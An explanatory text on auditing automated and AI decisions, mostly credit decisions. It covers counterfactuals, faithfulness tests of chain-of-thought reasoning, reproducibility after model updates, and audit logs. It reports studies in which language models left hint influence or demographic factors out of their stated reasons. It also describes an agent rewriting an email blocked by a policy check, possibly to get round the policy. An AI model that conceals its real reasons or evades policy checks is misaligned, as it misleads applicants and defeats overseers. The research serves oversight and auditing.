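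Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals will often help people more than the single closest one. The applicant can pay down her cards, so she can aim for the figure of 54. She can't undo a missed payment, but if she has really missed only one, she can tell from the third row that the record is wrong and that she was refused the loan because of the error.

A counterfactual describes what the model would decide if some inputs changed and all others stayed fixed, so acting on it may not produce the predicted decision. Someone who pays off her cards with a new loan, for example, may change several inputs at once. The bank might also replace the model before she applies again.

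A true counterfactual can also leave out an unlawful reason, like the letter that truthfully cited a woman's low income when the bank had refused her because of her sex. A verifier looking for a forbidden factor has to change that factor and run the model again.

### Testing a reason by changing it

Attributions and counterfactuals come from calculations on the model. The reasons a language model writes are more of its output, and they may have little to do with what determined the decision. A tester can check by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes.

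Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and gives her missed payments as the reason. The tester runs the application several times and notes how often the model refuses it. The tester then changes the three missed payments to none, leaves everything else the same and runs it the same number of times. If the stated reason was decisive, refusals should become much rarer. As a control, the tester also changes something the model did not give as a reason, such as the applicant's name, which should make no difference. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes the same kind of test, altering the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

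Researchers test faithfulness in other ways. According to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), some edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

A decision that stays the same when the stated reason is removed doesn't always show that the reason was false. For example, an applicant with utilisation of 100 and three missed payments scores 2.9 in the original credit model. The missed payments add 0.9 to her score, but without them she still scores exactly 2.0 and the bank still refuses her. Some tests therefore measure how far the model's probabilities shift, as well as whether its answer changes. The Correlational Counterfactual Test compares the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the feature that changed.

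Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for such causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that returns random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a different range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names very likely caused it.

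Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at about $1 to $2. They treat only the measured results as ground truth, because they expect many of the explanations based on those results to be partly wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. This test used two fairly small models and tools that could only read the activity, not alter it, so other methods may do better. For now, a verifier who doubts a language model's stated reason will usually learn more by changing the input and running the model again than by looking inside it.

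### How much language models leave out

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier work on whether this text is faithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a suggested answer in the question could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

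Young extended this method to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question were influential 10,276 times.

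One classifier, which used another language model as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second, which looked for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the figure at 82.6%. The gap was much larger for some hints:

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (single judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
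|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Part of the gap probably arises because the classifiers count different things. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Their results can differ because a model can mention a hint, dismiss it and still follow it.

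The models also differed widely. By the single judge's count, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged influential hints 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, and size did not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the classifier was more lenient and the model may have changed since. A single faithfulness percentage for language models would therefore mean very little.

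Verification also depends on whether the verifier sees the system's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words referring to the hint but the final answer did not. Both referred to it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who sees only the final answer would therefore miss the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

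Exam questions with planted hints are an artificial test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated factors in hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, without choosing the factors in advance. A language model read a few applications and proposed features that might matter. The researchers produced two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and compared the decisions. They reported a feature if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model making them cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

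The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications and seven models. Unstated factors shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the models approved women slightly more often than men with the same finances. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, its explanations described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

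Each of these written justifications would look reasonable on its own. The researchers found the discrepancy only because they had a second run for comparison. The effects are small, however, and the rewriting may sometimes have changed more than the intended feature. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the systems banks are considering now.

### What imperfect reasons can still do

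Whoever supplies an explanation may be able to make it misleading, so explanations need checking, particularly when the supplier has an interest in the outcome. Cryptographic proofs can show that an explanation was computed as claimed, but not that it answers the verifier's question.

Flawed reasons can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can remain very informative for monitoring even when it is not fully faithful. Even a refusal letter that leaves out utilisation and ranks the factors badly can reveal a wrong input, as the benefit letter with the wrong income did. Laws that require lenders to give reasons are partly meant to reveal such errors.

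Stated reasons can also reveal a forbidden factor and so show an auditor what to investigate. In experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, many influential factors were not counted as unstated because the models had cited them openly. Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually explicit about demographic factors. In university admissions, it listed an applicant's background as a point in her favour because it "adds diversity value".

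An auditor who finds a forbidden factor among a system's stated reasons has good cause to look further, but she learns little from its absence. Even an explicit denial proves nothing by itself. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as irrelevant, but only a test with altered applications can show whether they affected the outcome.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes building this kind of test into the decision record. For every consequential choice delegated to an AI agent, the record should list the options, the choice, the reasons, the level of confidence and a condition, testable by a third party, that would have reversed the choice. Lumbroso argues that if this condition is neither stated nor recoverable from the reasons, nobody can tell the decision from a rubber stamp, which would have approved anything.

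For the credit applicant, the record might say that the bank would have approved the loan if her utilisation had been below 55. Lumbroso's test of a record like this has two parts:

1. A reader who took no part in the decision sees only the record and predicts what a particular change would do. She should predict an approval if utilisation falls to 54, and no change if only the applicant's name is different.
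2. Someone gives the same version of the model the original task again, once unchanged and once with the alteration, and withholds the record both times. The difference between the two results shows whether the prediction was right.

If utilisation of 54 still leads to a refusal, the stated condition may be invented. If the new name leads to an approval, the decision may rest on something the record omits. Either mismatch only justifies an investigation, because the model may be unstable or the re-run may lack some of the original context. A correct prediction shows that the record predicts the model's choices, but the bank could still have set the cut-off in the wrong place.

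Lumbroso supports the proposal with illustrations from his own work, not controlled evidence. In one, a draft record about a public software tool he maintains recommended changing a default setting. A collaborator checked the stated premise against the code and found that the setting had already been at the recommended value since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake in the record. He doesn't claim that the format led to the discovery, and nobody yet knows how often such records would pass the two-part test in a working bank. The second part of the test requires the original task and the same version of the model, so a bank that has kept only the written reasons can't carry it out.

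## What must be kept to run a decision again

To re-run the invented benefit decision, an auditor needs little more than the program and the income on record. An AI agent that decides on loans leaves much more to keep:

| What to keep | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | The applicant's file may have changed since |
| The exact model | A newer version may decide differently |
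| Prompts | They tell the model what the policy is and which answers it may give |
| Settings | They control how far chance affects the answer |
| Tool responses | The same database query may return something else today |
| Intermediate outputs | Later steps may work from a summary and never see the application |
| Thresholds | They turn a risk estimate into a decision |

Han recommends keeping most of these together in a form that someone can run, with a copy of the model and not just its name.

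If several agents share the work, the bank also has to record how it arranged them. Han gave 32 constructed financial cases to a single agent and to a chain of ten agents, both built on the same model. Each arrangement produced the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to p^(1/T).

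Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, their probabilities are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, so the software picks "approve" 69% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it always picks "approve", the most likely token. Another setting, the *random seed*, is the number from which the software generates its random choices. The same seed gives the same choices if nothing else has changed.

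Han measured the effect of these settings on a small model running on a local machine. The 32 cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing, and Han ran each one five times. Each score is the average share of runs that gave a case's most common decision.

| Temperature | Seed | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Different each time | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Not set | Different each time | 0.912 | 0.794 |
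| Not set | Not set | 0.831 | 0.744 |

A temperature of 0 removes the random choice, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on how they group it:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register beside 10²⁰. The rounding errors in a language model are usually far smaller. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

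Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this variation comes mainly from changes in how many requests a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation on his blog. A server handles requests from many users in a *batch*, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. Batch size affects how the software groups its sums, and so how it rounds them. A bank could therefore get a different answer because other customers were busy, and it has no way to record or repeat those conditions.

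Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a lab ran the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. When the lab used software that does the arithmetic the same way for any batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Morph, which sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%. Whoever runs the server can therefore remove this source of variation by accepting the overhead, but a customer who rents access can't.

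Differences in wording don't always change a decision. Han tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, with a fixed version and a temperature of 0, and it departed from its usual decision in 1 of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's default settings, did so in 1 of 960. In that run, Opus referred a clear credit approval to a human reviewer because of a single late payment, a reason that a reviewer might well have accepted. Haiku's one exception isn't enough to estimate a rate, as Han acknowledges, but it shows that a fixed version and a temperature of 0 don't guarantee the same decision.

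Tool data can change the result even if the model behaves identically. The credit applicant in the earlier example, with utilisation of 70 and three missed payments, scored 2.3 when the limit was 2.0. By the time of the audit she has paid her cards down to 40. An agent that queries the credit bureau again will calculate 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and approve her. To re-run the original decision, the auditor has to block the new query and give the agent the stored response. This works only if the agent makes the same queries as before, because there is no stored response for a query it didn't make the first time.

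### When the provider changes the model

Many institutions rent a language model from a provider, which can replace or withdraw it. Han tested how this affects past decisions by giving the same 32 cases and instructions to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days, running every case three times on each release. Han had no real past decisions to recover, so the first release's most frequent answer to each case served as the past decision.

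The second release matched all 32 original answers. The third matched 29, an agreement of 0.906. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" in place of "buy". The fourth release changed the answers in different cases than the third did. A bank that tracked only the overall agreement would therefore not know which of its past decisions to re-examine.

Anthropic had also removed the temperature setting. When Han asked Claude Opus 5 to run at a temperature of 0, the server rejected the request with a message that temperature was deprecated. A bank that had recorded a temperature of 0 could not have used it on the new model. Anthropic had never let customers set the seed.

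An auditor who wants to know what the bank did last spring needs the old answers, even if the new ones are better. The experiment compared openly different releases, so it is not evidence that Anthropic secretly changes a model while keeping its version name. It also covers only 32 invented cases and one provider. If a provider won't hand over the old model, Han thinks the bank can only run a model on its own machines or delegate less.

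Lenders depended on outside systems before they had language models. Han looked at 24.4 million mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six US states that reported the most. In every year, two underwriting systems handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated assessments. A change to either system could stop many lenders at once from re-running old cases. The data don't show whether this has happened, because they don't record which lenders had access to earlier versions.

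### Case 2270

A re-run can also fail when nothing in the system is random. Han shows this with *logistic regression*, a long-established method that turns a weighted sum of an applicant's details into a probability. Using real applications for home equity credit published by the credit-scoring company FICO, Han fitted one model to 5,808 records and a refreshed model to 7,745, with the same code and the same five details of each applicant. Han then used both models to assess 1,937 applications that had not been used to fit either one.

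The policy was to approve an applicant whose estimated risk was below 0.45, deny one at 0.55 or above, and refer anyone in between. The refresh changed 23 of the 1,937 decisions, or 1.2%. Case 2270 was one of them:

| | Original model | Refreshed model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.7901 | 0.7899 |
| Estimated risk in Case 2270 | 0.5580 | 0.5488 |
| Decision in Case 2270 | Deny | Refer |
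| Same result in ten runs | Yes | Yes |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad borrower a higher risk than a randomly chosen good one. AUC barely changed, so a bank checking only it would have seen no reason to worry.

The applicant's estimated risk fell by only 0.0092, but the original estimate was just 0.0080 above the threshold for denial. All 23 applicants whose decisions changed started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their estimates moved no further than a typical applicant's. Choosing other thresholds would not have solved the problem. Han tried 39 pairs, and the refresh changed at least 14 decisions with each.

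Both models have perfect current reproducibility, since each gives the same answer whenever someone runs it. But if the bank has kept only the refreshed model, it can't reproduce the denial in Case 2270. Historical reproducibility for that case is then zero, which the bank could not discover by running today's system twice.

An auditor who gets a referral where the record shows a denial might suspect that someone overrode the system. In the case of the invented benefit, such a mismatch did point to a process that nobody had authorised. Here the cause is innocent, which the auditor can prove by running the original model and getting 0.5580 and the denial. The auditor can also use that model to test the reasons the bank gave, whereas the refreshed model would explain a decision the bank never made.

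The 1.2% depends on the data, the thresholds and the size of the refresh, so it doesn't show how many decisions a refresh would change at a working bank. Han's preprint includes no estimate of how common such failures are. The distinction between current and historical reproducibility doesn't depend on how often they occur, though, because one case is enough to prove that a perfectly stable system can fail to recover a past decision.

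Han expects re-runs to fail after particular changes and not gradually with age. The preprint expresses this as a sum over all the changes between the decision and the audit:

exposure = Σ (how much the change matters to this decision) × (1 if nobody preserved the earlier state, 0 if someone did)

A five-year-old decision has zero exposure if the bank kept everything needed to run it again, while an update made this morning could make last week's decision impossible to recover. The experiments fit this prediction, but nobody has yet tested it against real banks' audit records.

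### How much information the record needs

Han also derives a minimum for the size of the record. It must hold at least the information about the process that the final decision does not reveal:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y)

B is the record, T is the process in as much detail as the verifier requires, and Y is the decision. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

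Suppose an agent takes an applicant's income from either payroll data or a tax return, and her credit history from any one of four bureaus. That makes eight possible routes. If the bank denies the loan and all eight are still equally likely, the record needs three bits to identify the route the agent took, because 2³ = 8. A two-bit record can take only four forms, so at least two routes would leave identical records. If only one route could have led to a denial, the denial would identify it and the bank would need to store nothing more.

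Meeting the minimum is not enough if the stored bits are about something else, such as the day of the week.

Chains of agents need larger records because each agent may pass on less than it received. For example, if an applicant earns 3,000 in some months and 500 in others, and the first agent reports only her average income of 1,750, no later agent can tell that her income was unstable. If the last agent cites that average to explain its decision, the explanation may describe its own step accurately but miss what happened earlier. Han proves that every step that drops relevant detail adds to what the bank must keep. A summary does no harm if it leaves out only what the verifier will never need.

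### Why stored files may not be enough

An institution can store every file and still be unable to repeat a decision if nobody can tell how the files fit together. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn a plain-language trading idea into working code. The system tests the code on past market data, a reviewing agent recommends whether to accept it, and separate software checks the evidence before the acceptance takes effect.

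The test used 44 records of past runs, covering 30 tasks. A language model acted as auditor and saw each record in three forms, with the same number of lookups for each. It had to find the exact location of particular pieces of evidence and the matching *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

| What the auditor saw | Evidence found exactly | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| All files, arranged by stage and linked | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
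| The same files without the arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

To replay a decision, the researchers repeated the checks and the market test, then used the reviewing agent's saved recommendation to work out whether the system should have accepted the strategy and which version it had accepted. The language model did not write the strategy or the review again, so sampling could not change them. The replay can show that the acceptance followed from the recorded steps, but not that the agents would take those steps again.

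The second row matters most because all the necessary files were there. They might have been usable with more lookups, and a replay counted only if several things matched, so one missing link could make a near success count as a failure. Mao and colleagues also designed both the arrangement and the test. A human auditor with a week might do better than 0 of 44, but a bank with thousands of disputed decisions can't spend that long on each.

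Agents often retry a step, and a record of only the final attempt can hide the earlier ones. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a policy check that blocks an agent's email. The agent rewrites the email, gets a person's approval on the second attempt and sends it. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

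One solution is a log that software can add to but never overwrite. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) presents MATRIX, a record-keeping layer built on this principle. When a retry succeeds, MATRIX adds a new entry and keeps the failed attempt, so an auditor can look at the current state or reconstruct an earlier one.

MATRIX also records which policies and facts each piece of work relied on. In a test where a policy changed, these links let the agents repeat 3 tasks instead of 18. An auditor could use the same links to find past decisions that relied on a policy the bank has since replaced. The tests were small and Salas wrote the cases, so the saving may not carry over to a real office. A rule meant to stop decisions on incomplete files failed when tested on material from outside its original setting, because it stopped decisions on complete files too, which suggests that it is hard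 to decide in advance what a complete record contains.

### When a required record is missing

A missing record can prevent a re-run and also stop an auditor from checking whether the system followed a rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when someone checks a log against a rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is *undecidable* from the record.

Suppose a rule forbids an agent from looking up anyone except the customer it is serving. The log records that the agent queried the database, but not what it asked for or what came back. More entries of the same kind would not help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and none of the relevant entries contains it, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. They admit the result is not deep, but it means that omitting one field from the log's format can make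 a rule uncheckable for every decision logged in that format.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. If an email has an attachment, the firm's policy requires someone to approve the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. The agent keeps one log, the server that issues approvals keeps another, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

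| Email | What the logs show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | An approval, then a delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment | Complied |
| tx-23 | A delivery and a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no approval in the server's complete log | Violated |
| tx-31 | No approval in the agent's log; the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |

For tx-31, either someone approved the email and the firm lost the approval, or nobody ever approved it. Both possibilities would leave the same surviving records, so "violated" and "complied" would each be wrong in one of the two cases, and "undecidable" is the only answer that can't be wrong. Zhao advises auditors to name the missing record and report its loss as a separate failing.

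It is less clear who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Zhao leaves open whether missing information in a record should ever count as a violation. A firm that expects awkward questions can benefit from keeping poor records if missing information never counts, but if it always counts, a failed hard drive can put an innocent firm in breach.

Confirming the firm's claim also takes much more evidence than refuting it. The single violation in tx-23 refutes the claim for the whole month. To confirm it, an auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval and know that no email had bypassed the logs.

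A digital signature doesn't prove that a log is complete. In another part of the example, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The signature can reveal a change to an existing entry, but not that an entry was never written. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. An institution that wants to prove its agent's log is complete therefore needs a second log that the agent doesn't control.

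The email example is a teaching case, and Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent. Policymakers already agree on the general aim of auditability. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The operator has to work that out before the agent starts, because an auditor can't recover a field the system never recorded.

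Writing the records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Protecting privacy is harder. Zhao recommends that the second log contain only the fields needed to check the rule, with limits on who can see them and for how long. But a full re-run of a loan decision needs the applicant's whole file as it stood at the time, so the bank may have to keep that file for years after she has moved to another bank.

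## What a matching re-run shows

If the bank has kept everything needed to re-run a decision, and an auditor re-runs it and gets the recorded result, the match is evidence that the recorded system made the decision. The strength of that evidence depends on what the auditor compared, and even a perfect match does not show whether the decision was right.

### What the auditor compares

Khatchadourian's framework for replaying agents has five levels of comparison:

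| Level | What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | The agent escalates a case once and dismisses it the next time |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called | A lookup that appears in only one run |
| Order of tools | The names, their order and any repeats | A lookup the agent made twice |
| Arguments | Also what the agent asked each tool for | The same lookup for a different customer |
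| Results | Also what each tool returned | A different answer to the same query |

Each of the four tool levels includes the one above it, so two runs that call the same tools in the same order also use the same set of tools. The decision is not part of this hierarchy.

Three configurations from the 2,957 recorded runs show how much the level matters. Each figure is the percentage of 50 cases in which every run matched.

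| Model and task | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 86 | 100 | 92 |

On the compliance cases, Sonnet always called the same tools and varied only their order or how often it used them, which may not matter. In 44% of the data cases, it called different tools from one run to the next. GPT-OSS's tool calls varied less than its decisions. In three cases it called the same tools in the same order every time but still changed its decision, so an auditor who compared only the calls would have missed the change.

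Case DQ-001, one of Sonnet's data cases, is an invented trade record with a negative price. The recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs. In the first, the agent looked up the details, checked earlier fixes twice, consulted reference data and called the tool that escalates a case to a person. In the other two, it checked earlier fixes three times and never called the escalation tool. An auditor comparing only the decisions would not know that the agent had asked for human attention in one of the three runs.

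Even the matching labels are ambiguous. When the software that read the agent's answers couldn't find a valid decision, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the logs don't show when this happened. Each of the three labels could therefore record either a decision by the agent or an answer the software couldn't read.

Those logs did not consistently keep arguments and results. A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), ran newer models on the same kinds of task three times per case in July 2026 and kept fuller records. The figures here are the average share of a case's runs that gave its most common result, so they are not comparable with the table above.

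| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Comparing results as well made no difference, because the simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same query. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. However, it worded one search differently in the first run and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Some of the other variation was probably harmless, since an exact comparison counts any rewording of the reason for an escalation as a difference.

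The number of runs also affects the score. If an agent gives one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k independent runs all match is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

The chance that all runs match is 82% for two runs, 73% for three and about 43% for eight. The agent is equally unstable throughout, but more runs leave more room for a different answer. In the earlier study, models on rented servers had three runs per case and local models had eight, so comparing their scores directly favours the models on rented servers.

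Runs can also match because their records share the same gap. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record of 48 perfectly matching runs of a small reconciliation task. The records still matched perfectly, even when every call was deleted. Comparing them with a separate record, made as each tool finished, revealed all the deletions.

### Repeating a decision without making one

Han's single agent and chain of ten agents were each perfectly repeatable but disagreed on 16 of 32 cases. If each case has one right action, at least one arrangement was wrong in each of those 16. Their average accuracy therefore can't be above 75%, even though both would score 100% on a test of repeatability.

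Han found a more extreme example with 32 real credit applications. An earlier credit model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. A small language model, working as a single agent at a temperature of 0, assessed each application five times. For each application, all five records were identical, and the model approved all 32. The earlier model may have been too strict with some of the 12 applications it denied, so approving them is not a proven error, but a bank has no reason to consult a system that approves every application.

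To detect this, Han measures *verdict differentiation*, which is how evenly a system spreads its decisions over the actions it may take:

D = H(q) / log L

Here H is entropy, L is the number of allowed actions, and q is the share of cases that get each action, counting only the most common decision in each case. D is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if the cases are spread evenly across the allowed actions.

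| System | Approve | Refer | Deny | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier credit model | 10 | 10 | 12 | 1.00 |
| One agent, temperature 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty agents, smaller model | 0 | 2 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Fifty agents, larger model | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0.21 |

The earlier model's score is high because Han picked a balanced sample. The two chains of fifty agents ran without a fixed temperature. They had the same design and read the same applications, but one denied almost everyone and the other referred almost everyone to a human.

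Agreement can even improve because a system has stopped distinguishing between cases. On the 32 constructed cases, the smaller model's agreement across runs rose from 0.750 with five agents to 0.875 with forty, so a bank that tracked only agreement would have thought the longer chain more reliable. But D fell from 0.336 to 0.086, and the forty-agent chain escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared.

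D has its own limitations. A system that sorted applicants by surname could score 1, and a system that approved 32 excellent applicants would rightly score 0. D is also unstable in small samples; one value rose from 0.214 to 0.414 when Han recalculated it from three runs per case.

### Why a match is not evidence of correctness

A deterministic system repeats its wrong decisions as faithfully as its right ones. In terms of probability, evidence should change a verifier's mind only if it is more likely when the decision is right than when it is wrong:

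odds after a match = odds before × P(match if right) / P(match if wrong)

When someone re-runs a deterministic system under the original conditions, the result is certain to match whether the original decision was right or wrong, so a match doesn't change the odds that it was right. An auditor who thought a refusal was 80% likely to be right should still think so after any number of matches.

Han proves a similar result by comparing a system that always takes the right action with one that takes the same action in every case. Each system repeats its action whenever a given case is re-run, so no measure of agreement between runs can distinguish them. An auditor who wants to tell them apart needs to know the right answer to a case or compare cases that should come out differently.

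The argument is weaker for systems that involve chance. If a language model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, a match is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the model repeats right answers 95% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time. A match then raises an 80% chance of being right to about 84%. But errors can be very stable, and the gain disappears if the model repeats wrong answers as often as right ones.

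Khatchadourian tested two gates, programs that decide whether to allow a banking agent's proposed action, block it or send it for review. Each gate processed 108 invented situations three times, and explicit rules determined the right answer to each.

| | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with its own most common answer | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
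| Situations with the same wrong answer all three times | 9 | 46 |

The more repeatable gate was wrong far more often. It never allowed a forbidden action, but it blocked 40 of the 107 permitted requests and allowed 36 of the 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence.

A match is better evidence about process, though a match between two labels is weaker evidence than it seems. In the credit experiment that included Case 2270, the refreshed model made the same decision as the original on 1,914 of 1,937 applications. An auditor who mistakenly ran one model instead of the other would therefore still match the recorded decision 98.8% of the time. Comparing the estimated risks to four decimal places would be much more likely to reveal the mistake.

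Once a verifier knows which system made a decision, she can use that system's track record. If follow-up data on outcomes show that the system is right in 95% of similar cases, she can apply that figure to this decision. The figure comes from the follow-up data, and the re-run establishes only that it applies here.

Scientists often make a related distinction between reproducing an analysis and replicating a finding, although fields use the words differently. Reproducing an analysis means getting the same numbers by running the same calculation on the same data, while replicating a finding requires collecting new data and finding it again. Khatchadourian published a script that recalculates the replay percentages from the saved logs without running any model. Anyone who uses it should get 84% and 26%. But if some of the logged "quarantine" labels were unreadable answers, the script will count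 them as decisions every time. Only new runs with better logs could show how often the agent actually made a decision.

### Reaching the answer another way

*Independent rederivation* means reaching the decision again with a different system, team or body of evidence, so that the original's errors don't automatically carry over. Unlike a re-run, it can be evidence that the decision is correct.

Suppose two systems are each right 95% of the time on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

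0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 99.7%

If the two systems make identical errors, they always agree, and the answer is still right only 95% of the time. In general, how often a matching answer is right depends on the correlation r between the systems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each system has an error rate of e, both are wrong in a fraction e² + r × e × (1 − e) of cases.

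| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.21 | 1.25% | 7.5% | 98.7% |
| 0.56 | 2.91% | 4.2% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 0% | 95.0% |

The middle rows use error correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured them in language models judging which of two responses was better. The correlation averaged 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. At 0.56, two systems that agree are wrong about 3% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as if their errors were independent.

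Which parts of a re-run need to be independent of the original depends on the error. In the invented benefit, a second program by a different team would repeat the clerk's mistake about the claimant's income if it read the same record, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as a payslip. If the original programmer got the rate wrong, a second team that read the statute would find the error, but a team that worked from the first team's specification would repeat it. For the same reason, election officials check counting software by having people count paper ballots by hand.

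### How often language models make the same mistakes

Running a second language model is an easy way to rederive a decision, so it matters whether models from different companies make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the one with 349 models, where random guessing would give 13%.

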